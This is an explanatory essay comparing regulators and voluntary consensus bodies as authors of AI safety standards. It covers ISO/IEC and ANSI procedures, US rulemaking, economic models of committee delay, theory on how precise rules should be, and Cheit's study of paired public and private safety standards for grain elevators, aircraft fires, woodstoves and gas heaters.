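# Who should write AI safety standards: regulators or voluntary consensus bodies

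## What technical standards are and who writes them

A technical standard is a document, meant for repeated use, that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for a product, test or practice. Standards specify the distance between the rails of railway tracks, the shape of electrical plugs and how laboratories measure lead in paint. Governments and standards organisations now write them for artificial intelligence (AI), including standards for testing AI models and for the records developers keep of those tests. This raises the practical question of who decides what counts as an adequate safety test for an AI model, and in how much detail.

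Regulators or voluntary consensus bodies could write AI safety standards. In a regulator-led process, a government body decides the content of the standard, whether or not it consults others. A consensus body is a voluntary organisation that adopts a standard when the affected parties substantially agree, after trying to resolve objections. Many people think governments specify too much detail and consensus bodies too little. Testing that view requires first defining "standard", "consensus" and "strict", because people use these words in several senses.

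### Standards, laws and principles

The best-known definition of a standard comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Their shared vocabulary, Guide 2 (ISO/IEC, 2004), defines a standard as a document that is established by consensus, approved by a recognised body, and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. It is meant for common and repeated use, to achieve the best degree of order in a given setting.

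Taken literally, that wording excludes any text that a ministry wrote alone, so a comparison of regulators and consensus bodies as authors needs a wider definition. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an interview study with 50 experts on AI standards, adopts the ISO/IEC wording but also cites a wider definition from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, which covers rules from any expert body, including business consortia. Circular A-119, the White House budget office's policy on federal use of standards (OMB, 2016), uses the term "government-unique standard" for one that the federal government develops for its own regulations, purchases or programmes.

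Unlike a law, a standard is binding only when a statute, a contract or a large customer requires compliance. World Trade Organization rules use "technical regulation" for a document that sets mandatory requirements for product characteristics or production methods. A standard and a technical regulation can have identical wording. Guide 2's general term for both is "normative document". *Concepts, terms, definitions*, the Croatian standards institute HZN's version of the Guide 2 vocabulary, applies that term to standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations.

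OMB's definition of a technical standard includes test methods, sampling procedures, terminology and formats for exchanging information, but excludes institutional codes of ethics and professional standards of personal conduct. A statement of principle, such as a company's promise to develop AI responsibly, is therefore not a technical standard. A standard could specify how to carry out an AI evaluation, meaning a test or other assessment of what a system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. It could also specify the form of AI documentation, meaning a structured record of a model, its data, its tests and its limits, for users, regulators or the public.

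### How a consensus body writes a standard

"Consensus" in standards-setting requires less agreement than the word suggests in ordinary speech. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, defines it as substantial agreement among the parties with a direct and material interest (ANSI, 2025). This takes more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, and the developer must consider all views and objections and try to resolve them. In an example rule that ANSI gives, a majority of the committee must return a ballot, abstentions included, and two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. Under that rule, a committee of thirty could approve a standard with eight votes in favour if sixteen members returned ballots and four of them abstained. The duty to answer objectors protects them more than the vote count does.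 The developer must tell each objector in writing how it handled the objection and why, and must report unresolved objections to the whole committee, whose members can then change their votes.

OMB adds requirements for the body itself, five in all:

- Openness: interested parties can take part on a non-discriminatory basis, under transparent procedures.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates.
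- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows time to review drafts, and resolves conflicting views fairly.
- An appeals process: someone impartial hears procedural complaints.
- Consensus: general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

Under ANSI's historical criteria for balance, no single interest category, such as producers or users, may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. For other standards, the limit is half. However, ANSI requires a test for dominance only if an interested party alleges it in writing.

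It is debatable how much these words guarantee. In *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, Contreras (2019) observes that such criteria have no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply them differently. The criteria can still matter in court. In another article, Contreras (2019) recounts an antitrust suit by the testing firm NSS Labs against AMTSO, a body that writes standards for testing anti-virus software. AMTSO invoked a 2004 US statute that shields standards developers from the harshest form of antitrust liability. The statute defines these developers by the same five attributes, so writing standards is not enough to qualify. In June 2019 the Justice Department intervened to argue that whether AMTSO qualified was a question of fact, which the court could not settle by dismissing the claim.

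Part 1 of the joint ISO/IEC *Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the steps for international standards. National standards bodies cast the votes, and those that have signed up to work on a given committee are its participating members.

1. A national body, another committee or an approved outside organisation proposes a standard and attaches an outline, a first draft or an existing document as a base. Members have twelve weeks to vote. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members voting approve and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, nominate experts to do the work.
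2. A working group of those experts writes a working draft. In ISO's own summary of the process, they act as independent experts and not as national delegates.
3. The committee draft goes out for comment, for eight weeks by default. The committee has to respond to every comment, and the drafts continue until the chair judges that the participating members have reached consensus, or the committee drops or defers the project.
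4. All national bodies vote on the enquiry draft over twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical reasons.
5. If the text changes on technical points after that vote, a final draft normally goes to a six-week ballot with the same thresholds. Nobody can make further technical changes at this stage.
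6. ISO or IEC publishes the standard.

The comment period and ballots alone add up to 38 weeks at their default lengths. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final-draft stage within 36 months, unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to twelve months. Committees that cannot settle every technical issue in time may publish a lesser document, a Technical Specification, while they continue to seek agreement.

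The chair has considerable power in the third step. Consensus requires the absence of "sustained opposition" from any important part of the interests concerned, and the committee's leadership decides which interests are concerned and whether the opposition comes from an important part of them. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but the opponents have no veto. A participating member has eight weeks to appeal a decision that breaks the rules, or one that it considers contrary to the interests of trade or of public factors such as safety. The appeal can go from the technical committee to a management board and then to a council board, whose decision is final. Appeals over the drafts themselves qualify only if they raise a question of principle or if the content could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC, and work on the text continues during the appeal.

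According to the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, standards bodies generally review each published standard at least every five years, which will probably be too infrequent for AI.

### How a regulator writes one

Rulemaking procedures differ between countries, and the American one is a convenient example because its steps are public and courts enforce them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), Congress first grants an agency the authority to make rules on a subject, partly because the agency has technical expertise that legislators lack; the more precise the statute, the less the agency has left to decide. Agency staff then draft a proposed rule and publish it with a reference to its legal authority. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days.

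The agency reviews the comments and may change the text. It then publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose and responses to the comments. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. An office within OMB reviews both the proposed and final versions of "significant" rules before they are published. It checks that they fit the President's policy and, for rules with large economic effects, examines the agency's cost-benefit analysis.

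Once an agency issues a rule, a person harmed by it can usually sue, and a judge can strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, infringed a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. A court can also order action from an agency that has delayed unreasonably. Congress can still repeal the rule.

An agency can shorten this process. It need not invite comment on guidance documents, which do not have the force of a rule, and it may skip advance comment on a binding rule if it finds "good cause", such as an emergency. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined 116 major rules that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025 as "interim final" rules, which take effect before comments are collected. Agencies cited good cause for about 71 per cent of them and asked for comments afterwards on 99 per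 cent. The report did not assess whether the agencies' reasons were sound.

Formal rules require both agencies and standards committees to hear and answer objections. Once an agency has done so, it can issue a rule that most commenters dislike, provided that its reasons hold up in court, whereas a committee still has to win a ballot.

### Arrangements in between

Many standards come from a mixture of the two. In one arrangement, the government states what it needs and asks a consensus body to write the text. The European Union does this systematically through harmonised standards, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it satisfies the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.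 European standards bodies are preparing harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act.

A regulator can also cite an existing standard that it did not commission. Citing the standard in a rule makes it legally binding and, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, saves the regulator from recreating complex specifications. US policy strongly favours this method. OMB directs agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own unless that would be unlawful or "impractical", and to report their reasons when they do otherwise. The exception is broader than it sounds, because "impractical" includes a standard that would be inadequate, ineffectual or less useful than another. One drawback of citation is that the cited text may be under copyright and not free to read. Another is that a rule that names one edition may become outdated when the standards body issues the next.

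Sometimes the government writes the first draft of a standard and hands it to a standards body. ISO/IEC procedures allow this, since a proposer may attach an existing document as the starting point, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, has drafted AI texts intending to hand them over. The government can also run the consensus process itself. Under NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), its information technology laboratory develops standards by canvass and commits to ANSI's due process requirements. Agency staff also sit on other organisations' committees, where OMB encourages them to participate and vote as equal members.

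Finally, a government may let a consensus body write the standard but keep a backstop, the power to set or correct the standard if that body fails to deliver an adequate one. American agencies have a general backstop, since they may decline an existing standard that does not serve their needs and may develop their own where no suitable one exists. The European counterpart is the common specification, a set of technical requirements that the Commission may adopt when suitable harmonised standards are missing. Even an unused backstop can matter, because committee members have a reason to finish if they expect the government to step in otherwise.

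### What a standard regulates

Interoperability standards let things work together, as a common track gauge lets one company's trains run on another's line. Safety standards limit harm, often to people who had no part in the transaction. Roberts and Ziosi note that companies readily adopt interoperability standards because compatibility gains them customers, whereas safety standards typically need a push from regulation, reputation or commercial pressure. Companies' incentives also differ when they help write the standards. A manufacturer on a track-gauge committee may fight for its own gauge but still wants one that works, while a manufacturer on a safety committee may be better off with a standard that requires little. Evidence from interoperability committees therefore may not apply to safety committees.

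Standards also differ in what they specify. Suppose the aim is to stop a chatbot from helping anyone make a weapon. A design standard specifies how to build the chatbot, for example by requiring the developer to pass every answer through a particular type of filter. A performance standard specifies the result, in this case that the chatbot must not give usable instructions, and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. A process standard specifies steps the organisation must take, such as naming a person responsible for testing, keeping a log and testing again after each update.

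OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible, and recognises that many standards mix performance and prescriptive requirements. The preference makes sense because performance standards leave room for better designs, but they also require a test that can measure the result. Where no reliable test exists, standards writers may have to specify the design or process instead, and an organisation can follow every step of a process standard and still release an unsafe product.

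### Too little detail, too much, and strictness

Under-specification means fixing too little for two competent readers to agree whether a product complies, or for the standard to achieve its purpose. Over-specification means fixing more detail than the purpose needs, so that the text excludes equally good or better solutions or soon goes out of date. An invented example makes the difference easier to see. In a red-team test, people play the attacker and try to make an AI model do what its developer meant to prevent. Here the worry is again that the chatbot will help someone to make a chemical weapon, and a first attempt at a clause might run:

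> Before release, the developer shall carry out appropriate red-teaming and address any significant risks.

One developer asks two engineers to try their luck for an afternoon. Another hires outside chemists for six weeks. Both can claim to comply, and an inspector has nothing in the text with which to contradict either of them. A more useful clause would be:

> Before release, at least three chemists from outside the company shall spend 200 hours in total trying to obtain instructions for making any substance on the attached list. They shall test the version the public will use and may attack it in any way they choose. The developer shall record each method, the hours spent and every success, and shall not release the model if an independent reviewer judges any answer usable.

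This fixes who does the testing, on what, for how long, and what counts as failure. It leaves the methods of attack to the testers. It isn't airtight: two reviewers could disagree about "usable", and someone has to keep the list current. But most disputes about compliance would now be about facts. The third version goes further:

> Testers shall submit the 500 English prompts in Annex B, once each, using version 2.1 of the listed software. The model passes if at least 475 answers begin with a refusal phrase from Annex C.

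Any two inspectors would reach the same verdict, but it would mean little because the developer can train the model to refuse those 500 prompts. The test doesn't cover attacks discovered later or the same requests in French. A model fails if it words its refusal differently, and a laboratory gets no credit for a better method.

But whether detail is excessive depends on the purpose. Comparing twenty models, or following one model from year to year, would require everyone to use the same prompts, so the free-form attack in the second clause would be the wrong choice.

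A standard's strictness is how much safety it requires, which is separate from how detailed it is. Changing 200 hours to 2,000 in the second clause would make it far stricter but no more detailed. The third clause is precise but lax, because a model could give dangerous answers to 25 of the 500 prompts and still pass. A vague clause can also be strict, such as "the model shall never help anyone to make a weapon", which allows no exceptions but provides no way to check compliance. In its advice to agencies on choosing a standard, OMB lists the level of protection and the clarity and detail of the language as separate factors, and warns that a standard "may contain too much detail as well as too little". A complaint that a committee has produced a weak standard can therefore mean either that nobody can tell who complies or that the standard is too easy to meet, and adding detail addresses only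 the first problem.

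## What formal models predict about committees and precise rules

Economists have mostly studied standards committees as a way to choose between incompatible technologies, so their models deal with interoperability far more than with safety. The models still help explain why a committee whose members all want a standard may take years to agree on one. Law-and-economics scholars study how much detail a rule should contain. Nobody has combined these two lines of work into a theory of who should write safety standards.

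### Committees compared with markets

Suppose two firms have each designed a plug. Both earn more if they share a design, but each earns most if the shared design is its own. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares three ways for the firms to settle this. In the market, they do not negotiate. Either firm can commit irrevocably to its own design, and they end up sharing a design if one commits first and the other follows. In a committee, they negotiate before either commits. In a hybrid, they negotiate, but either firm may commit at any time.

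*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models the market as a game of "grab the dollar". A firm that grabs alone wins, but if both grab at once they end up with incompatible products. The paper models the committee as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give way. If neither gives way, they lose only time.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A shared design is worth $4 million to the firm that proposed it and $2 million to the other firm, while incompatible products are worth nothing to either. Each round of delay reduces these values by a tenth. Both firms follow the same strategy, and neither could gain by changing it alone. In the market, each firm then commits with a probability of about 54 per cent per round. They usually finish in the first round, but 37 per cent of the time they end up with incompatible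 products. In the committee, each firm holds out with a probability of about 91 per cent per round, and they meet again if both hold out or both give way. They always agree eventually, after six rounds on average. Each firm can expect about $1.98 million from the committee and $1.84 million from the market.

Farrell and Saloner's own model gives the same ranking. The committee is slower than the market but more likely to achieve coordination, and it does better even after allowing for the value of speed. The hybrid does better still. Firms' freedom to leave the negotiation improves the result, probably because a firm that commits ends the deadlock.

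Delay can also help to select good proposals. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) studied a war of attrition in which each member knows the quality of its own proposal but not of the others. Members with better proposals hold out longer, so waiting favours quality, but the loss from delay can outweigh the gain in quality, and the committee would then do better to pick a proposal at random immediately. A neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both methods, even if it knows nothing about the proposals. This supports a government backstop, even if the government has no expertise.

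### When consensus takes too long

In a war of attrition, members can only hold out or give way. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, lets them bargain as well. Each member sponsors one proposal, and each round has three steps:

1. Every member pays the cost of taking part and tries to improve its proposal, keeping the old version if the new one is worse.
2. The member with the best proposal asks the others to accept it and may offer concessions, such as a technical compromise or a cheap patent licence.
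3. The others vote. The committee adopts the proposal if all of them accept, and otherwise goes on to another round.

A member whose own proposal has lost votes yes if

π(q, 0) + γb ≥ βV.

Here π(q, 0) is the value to that member of someone else's proposal of quality q, b is what the proposer spends on a concession to that member, and γ is the fraction of that spending that benefits the member. On the right, V is the value of continuing to bargain, and β discounts that value because it comes later. If γ is one half, a proposer must spend $2 million to give another member a benefit worth $1 million.

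The committee therefore keeps bargaining until some proposal reaches a minimum quality. Some of this delay is worthwhile because the technology improves in the meantime. If members do not care whose proposal wins, or if concessions work as well as cash payments, they stop at the point that is best for the group. If winning brings private gains and concessions work less well than cash, the minimum is too high and the expected delay too long. The other members would rather try again with their own designs, and the leader is unwilling to concede enough to change their minds.

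Private gains can include royalties, a head start, or avoiding the cost of a redesign. If a committee adopted an AI developer's in-house safety test, the developer would avoid that cost. But Simcoe assumes that everyone benefits from a better standard and that everyone loses something by waiting. A company that would have to pay for tests that mainly protect other people may prefer to wait, so safety committees could be slower than the model implies.

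### The test on internet standards

Simcoe tested these predictions on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards used to run the internet. Most of its early members were academic and government researchers, but the private-sector share of participants rose from roughly half in 1993 to over 80 per cent by 2001, as the internet became commercial. For each draft, Simcoe calculated the proportion of commercial and network-provider addresses on the committee's mailing list during the previous year, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

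Committees with more company participants might be slow for other reasons, such as harder technical problems. Simcoe therefore used the IETF's informational and experimental documents as a comparison group. They go through the same publication process as standards and often come from the same committees, but the IETF does not endorse them and nobody has to comply with them, so companies have little reason to fight over their content. If technical difficulty were the whole explanation, these documents should also have taken longer as company participation rose.

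The data covered drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003, including 2,601 with at least one revision. Standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision, and the unendorsed documents took 595. In the main estimate, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days for standards, relative to the unendorsed documents. A 30-point rise therefore implies an extra 234 days, or about eight months.

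The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared only documents from the same committee, and to 4.2 when he left out the comparison documents. It rose to 12.3 after a correction for the possibility that authors had moved contested drafts off the standards track. Over 30 points, the estimates range from about four months to a year. All but the lowest depend on the assumption that unendorsed documents cause no commercial conflict. If they do cause conflict, the measured effect is probably too small.

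The evidence on concessions is weaker. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer, relative to the comparison documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade, since they cannot exchange patent licences or favours across several committees. But in the comparison within committees, the estimate fell to three months and was no longer statistically significant.

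Unlike the committee in the model, the IETF does not require unanimity. A committee chair decides whether there is "rough consensus", which requires support from well over half of the active participants. So serious delays can arise even when no single company has a veto. Delays were longest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were inventing new products. AI testing is probably more like that part of the internet than its settled core.

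### How much detail is worth writing

Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, starts from the American rule that retires airline pilots at sixty. A regulator who wants dangerous pilots to stop flying could write the rule in at least three ways:

- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday.
- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
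- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft if their age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements match a combination in the attached tables.

Everyone understands the birthday rule, but it grounds safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones in the air. "Unreasonable risk" is closer to what the regulator wants, but people will disagree about what it means. The tables might be clear and accurate but hard to use. Diver calls these three qualities transparency (the words have agreed meanings), congruence (the results match the purpose) and accessibility (people can apply the rule without much effort).

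These qualities can be measured, at least roughly, by giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who must follow the rule, as Diver suggests. Their agreement with one another indicates transparency, their agreement with the rule writer's intended answers indicates congruence, and the time they take indicates accessibility. A committee could try this on a draft AI standard before voting on it. If competent testers disagreed about which models passed, the draft would be under-specified. If the testers agreed with one another but reached verdicts the draft's writers thought wrong, more precision of the same kind would not help.

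The best level of detail for a rule depends on the benefits and drawbacks of adding detail. A clearer rule usually improves compliance and reduces disputes, but it takes more research and negotiation to write, and it may produce the wrong result in cases its writers did not foresee. Diver expects clear rules to be most valuable where violations are easy to hide or officials must decide many cases. Flexible or intricate rules make more sense where mistakes do serious harm.

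*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) adds the question of when to decide what a law requires. In this literature, a "rule" has its content fixed before people act, while a "standard" is an open-ended legal command that a court or official interprets afterwards. This is a different meaning from "technical standard". A rule might list the chemicals that a factory must not release, whereas an open-ended command would ban releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide which chemicals count. Rules usually cost more to write, but open-ended commands cost more each time someone has to interpret them. People are also less likely to act as the law intends if finding out what it requires is expensive.

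The number of cases therefore matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a detailed AI safety test costs $2 million more to write than a general instruction to "test adequately", and saves $50,000 in expert time and argument for each model tested. The test pays for itself after 40 cases:

$2,000,000 ÷ $50,000 = 40.

If new attack methods make the detailed test obsolete after 20 cases, it has saved only $1 million of its $2 million cost. Updates can make up the loss if they are cheap enough. If each $500,000 update keeps the test usable for another 20 cases, two updates bring the total cost to $3 million, and the test breaks even after 60 cases. Mistakes can also cancel the savings. If the test wrongly passes one more unsafe model per hundred cases than an expert would, and each such mistake causes $5 million of harm, the mistakes cost $50,000 per case. That equals what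 the test saves per case, so it never recovers its initial cost.

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, warns against confusing the timing of a decision with its level of detail. Many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what was safe. An open-ended command can also work like a rule if everyone knows officials will rely on a particular government study. A short clause on AI testing could therefore be clear enough if developers knew which published test inspectors would use.

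Kaplow also doubts two common signs of excessive detail, widespread disregard of the rules and high spending on compliance. A complex set of rules on routes for hazardous cargo still works if the few drivers who carry such cargo learn it, even if most drivers ignore it. High spending may mean that many people are finding out which of their activities are harmful and changing what they do.

### Do committees buy agreement with vagueness?

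The claim that committees reach agreement by leaving the wording vague is an inference from the committee models, which predict delay and the winning technology. Farrell and Saloner's firms choose between technologies, and Simcoe's members choose between proposals that differ in quality. Nobody in either model can offer a vaguer text in return for a vote. Simcoe's data do not test the claim either. Simcoe counted words such as "must" and "shall" in the first drafts, but did so to identify which documents were intended as standards.

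Other work gives some support to the inference. Farrell and Simcoe's survey of routes to compatibility describes committees that escape deadlock by agreeing on incomplete standards. Some of these standards include options that each vendor can use differently, and others are "frameworks" that cover only the parts on which members can compromise. *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell 1996) also discusses options as a way to reduce delay. An option need not be vague, since readers may know exactly what it permits, but a safety standard that made the difficult tests optional could be clear and still fail to protect people.

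Diver argues that agreement is harder to reach as a group grows and its members' values diverge, so the group is likely to prefer formulas like "unreasonable risk", which require members to agree on less. The effect should be stronger if fewer people later decide what the formula means. However, Diver is describing legislatures and government commissions with several members. By this reasoning, a divided commission would also write vague rules, while a small committee of like-minded engineers might not.

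Committees could also reach agreement by adding detail. If every member demands that its favourite test go into the standard, the easiest compromise may be to include them all. Simcoe notes a similar possibility, that concessions take the form of design by committee, in which an effort to satisfy conflicting demands lowers technical quality. We can't tell from theory alone which kind of compromise is more common, so comparisons of safety standards that a government and a private body wrote for the same hazard are better evidence.

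### What regulators have reason to do

A regulator can decide without winning a committee vote, which should save time. It may still choose the wrong amount of detail for its rules, because it bears only some of their costs. Diver considers an agency that minimises its own spending on writing and enforcing rules and ignores what they cost everyone else. If it enforces the rules itself, it may prefer rigid ones that inspectors can apply quickly, even if those rules impose pointless expense on employers or miss dangers to workers. Diver thinks this may help explain why health, safety and environmental regulators so often write inflexible rules.

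New agencies also have reason to hurry, because their leaders often stay only briefly and want quick results. Soon after its creation, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took thousands of detailed standards that private industry groups had written as voluntary guidelines and made them mandatory. It did not examine them critically, and only much later began to deal with the ones that made little sense. This history fits poorly with the view that governments write too much detail and private bodies too little.

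The same self-interest can produce vague rules. When courts or other agencies enforce a rule, its writer can save effort by being vague and leaving them to interpret it. Vague wording also hides controversial choices from opponents. In 1979 the US immigration service proposed a list of factors for deciding whether temporary visitors could become permanent residents, with six counting against them and five in their favour. It withdrew the list in 1981, saying that it could not foresee every relevant factor. Some of its officials had feared more litigation, although Diver argues that clearer criteria would probably have reduced the service's costs.

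These predictions assume an unusually selfish agency, and Diver acknowledges that legislators, budgets and public criticism make real agencies consider other people's costs. But that pressure is uneven. Airline pilots can organise against a retirement age much more easily than passengers can organise to defend it, so a regulator may hear far more about lost salaries than about the value of safer flights. Established companies may even lobby for vague rules. Diver suggests that American television stations benefited from obscure licensing criteria because the cost and uncertainty of a challenge discouraged competitors.

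Farrell and Simcoe list lack of expertise, capture by the regulated industry and lock-in to the government's choice as risks when governments intervene in highly technical standards. They see less reason for controversy where coordination is valuable and little is left to invent or dispute, as in choosing which side of the road to drive on. A standard format for reporting AI incidents might come close to meeting those conditions. A fixed method for finding dangerous behaviour in new models would not, because the methods are still changing and even a well-meaning regulator could easily make the wrong one compulsory.

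## Four safety hazards for which a government and a private body each wrote a standard

*Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit, 1990) compares four pairs of American standards. In each pair, a federal agency and a private organisation each wrote a standard for the same hazard: exploding grain elevators, fires on aircraft, woodstoves, or gas heaters that can poison people with carbon monoxide. Comparing standards for the same hazard controls for the possibility that regulators look strict merely because they take on problems that industry neglects. The remaining differences have more to do with who wrote the standard.

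Cheit, a political scientist, drew on committee records and 72 interviews, most with people who had worked on the standards or knew them well. He chose private organisations for their good reputations and left out trade associations, which he thought least likely to serve the public. Two of the four public rules came from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an agency he considered close to the worst case of government regulation. The study therefore shows private standards near their best.

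### Grain dust and aircraft fires

Grain elevators, the buildings where companies lift and store grain, fill with dust that can explode. Between 1976 and 1987, 273 explosions in American grain facilities killed 146 people. The first blast is often small, but it shakes dust off the walls, rafters and floor, and that dust fuels much larger explosions. A layer a hundredth of an inch thick is enough to spread the flame. To prevent explosions, owners can remove sources of ignition, such as sparks and overheated bearings, or remove the dust.

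The private standard came from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), whose volunteer committees write fire codes. It was fairly demanding about ignition but underspecified cleaning, requiring only that "dust shall be removed concurrently with operations". Committee members laughed when asked what this meant. After five explosions killed 59 people in one week of December 1977, the workplace regulator OSHA penalised several companies and cited the NFPA text in support. The commission that hears appeals against OSHA's penalties found the clause too ambiguous to enforce.

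Committee members told Cheit that they had no scientific basis for a more exact number. But the same standard required owners to clean grain driers every 168 hours, an interval the committee chose because it equals one week. Two organisations represented on the committee already used a limit of one-eighth of an inch of dust in their in-house standards. Cheit's explanation is that the members feared lawsuits, in which a precise clause would have made it easier to prove that an owner had broken it. Lawyers for the victims of an explosion routinely cite the industry's standard, and the two largest explosions of 1977 had led to settlements of about $25 million each.

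OSHA's rule required owners to act when dust reached one-eighth of an inch in any of three critical areas, but let them choose how to remove it. An expert panel had proposed one sixty-fourth of an inch, a compromise between its members. The rule took ten years and was immediately challenged in court, where the judges upheld everything except the dust limit and told OSHA to reconsider whether the industry could afford it. Estimates of the annual cost ranged from $113 million to $240 million, and Cheit put the annual benefits at between $143 million and $286 million. He judged the rule reasonable and the NFPA standard too lax.

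The same private organisation made the opposite error on aircraft. In June 1983 a fire that began in a lavatory killed 23 people on an Air Canada flight near Cincinnati. Under heavy pressure from Congress, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed and finished a rule within ten months. Airlines had to install smoke detectors in lavatories and extinguishers in lavatory bins. They also had to carry more hand-held extinguishers, at least two of them filled with Halon 1211, a gas that interrupts the chemical reaction in a fire.

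The FAA estimated benefits of $42.8 million against costs of $13.8 million. It assumed two catastrophic cabin fires every ten years, although the Air Canada fire was the first in the United States to kill anyone in flight. Assuming one fire instead could halve the benefits, but they would still exceed the costs. Cheit's conclusion that the rule was too strict therefore also depends on his other doubts. For example, household smoke detectors might work badly on aircraft, and the FAA had left out the cost of training crews to use Halon.

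The FAA official who drafted the rule did not know that NFPA had a standard for aircraft extinguishers until NFPA wrote to say so. NFPA's committee had recently more than doubled the number of extinguishers it required, demanded one within thirty feet of every passenger, and banned the carbon dioxide type. Cheit found no sign that the members had discussed cost, and an NFPA employee conceded that the costs probably exceeded the benefits. Yet the committee was timid about two measures that might have mattered more. It only recommended practice on live fires, and it only suggested flexible hoses, which made extinguishers almost ten times as effective in one airline's tests.

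### Woodstoves and gas heaters

OSHA and the FAA wrote their rules almost independently of the private standards. The CPSC knew the private standards for woodstoves and gas heaters and tried to fill gaps in them.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit company, tests products against standards that its own engineers write. Its woodstove standard was 61 pages long, 26 of them about optional electric blowers. Cast iron had to be at least an eighth of an inch thick. The pipe to the chimney had to survive a blow from a twenty-pound sandbag. In the fire tests, exposed walls near the stove could not get more than 117 degrees Fahrenheit hotter than the room. Many of these figures were educated guesses. The tester swung a two-inch steel ball at glass doors because an engineer thought this "seemed about right" for an accidental knock with a poker. UL used a similar test for portable video recorders.

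The CPSC became involved after a woodstove salesman in Michigan wrote to complain about poor labelling. Five years later it had a rule requiring a warning label and installation instructions. By then UL had changed its labels to match the proposal in almost every respect, and about 80 per cent of new stoves met the UL standard. The CPSC calculated that its rule would pay for itself if it prevented 7 per cent of fires, but one of its specialists told Cheit that information campaigns usually achieve about 2 per cent. At best, 70 per cent of stoves complied with the federal rule, fewer than complied with UL's voluntary standard.

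The CPSC's vague wording was partly to blame. It required labels to be "legible" and "conspicuous" but set no minimum size for the lettering. Some companies stamped the warning into an aluminium plate, and an enforcement official said nobody could read it.

Neither the CPSC's standard nor UL's dealt with creosote, a tarry residue that builds up in chimneys and is a leading cause of woodstove fires. The CPSC wanted to stay out of technical disputes. UL said it had no way to test for creosote, although another laboratory already did so as a consulting service. UL's tests used very dry wood, which makes results repeatable but produces far less creosote than the wood people burn at home. Testing a chatbot with a fixed list of prompts likewise makes results repeatable but less representative of ordinary use.

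The fourth pair of standards covered gas heaters that had no flue, so their fumes went into the room. In a closed bedroom they could produce enough carbon monoxide to kill. The CPSC blamed them for about seventy deaths a year, but the origin and accuracy of that figure are unclear. A committee of manufacturers, gas companies and others, administered by the American Gas Association's laboratory, wrote the private standard. It covered hot surfaces, valves, clothing that might catch fire and much else. The committee tightened it considerably between 1960 and 1980, while the average price of a heater rose from about $50 to $180.

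But the committee would not require a sensor that turned the heater off when oxygen ran low, although a European company had sold one since 1961. It listed the sensor as optional. Members said publicly that the technology was unproven. In private they gave Cheit another reason: juries would probably blame the user for a poisoning if the heater had no sensor, but would blame the manufacturer if a sensor had failed.

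The CPSC at first intended to ban the heaters. It then made the sensor compulsory from a fixed date and copied nearly all the technical content from the private text, including the oxygen level at which the heater must shut off. Once every new heater had a sensor and the private standard required one, the CPSC withdrew its rule. Industry representatives said they would have adopted the sensor anyway, though several of the laboratory's employees doubted it. Cheit judged both texts reasonable and thought the CPSC's was probably the best of the four public rules. In effect, the agency added one missing requirement and a deadline, and left the rest to the committee.

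### How Cheit reached the verdicts

| Hazard | Public standard | Verdict | Private standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain elevators | OSHA: act when dust reaches one-eighth of an inch | Reasonable | NFPA: remove dust during operations | Too lax |
| Aircraft fires | FAA: smoke detectors and more extinguishers | Too strict | NFPA: still more extinguishers | Too strict |
| Woodstoves | CPSC: warning label and instructions | Too strict | UL: construction rules and fire tests | Reasonable |
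| Gas heaters | CPSC: oxygen sensor and label | Reasonable | Gas committee: many safety tests, sensor at first optional | Reasonable |

The data were too poor for a proper cost-benefit analysis of each standard, so Cheit used a looser test. A standard fell within the "zone of reasonableness" if credible evidence suggested that its benefits were more than trivial and its costs did not greatly exceed them. (The printed definition has costs and benefits the wrong way round, but the verdicts make the meaning clear.)

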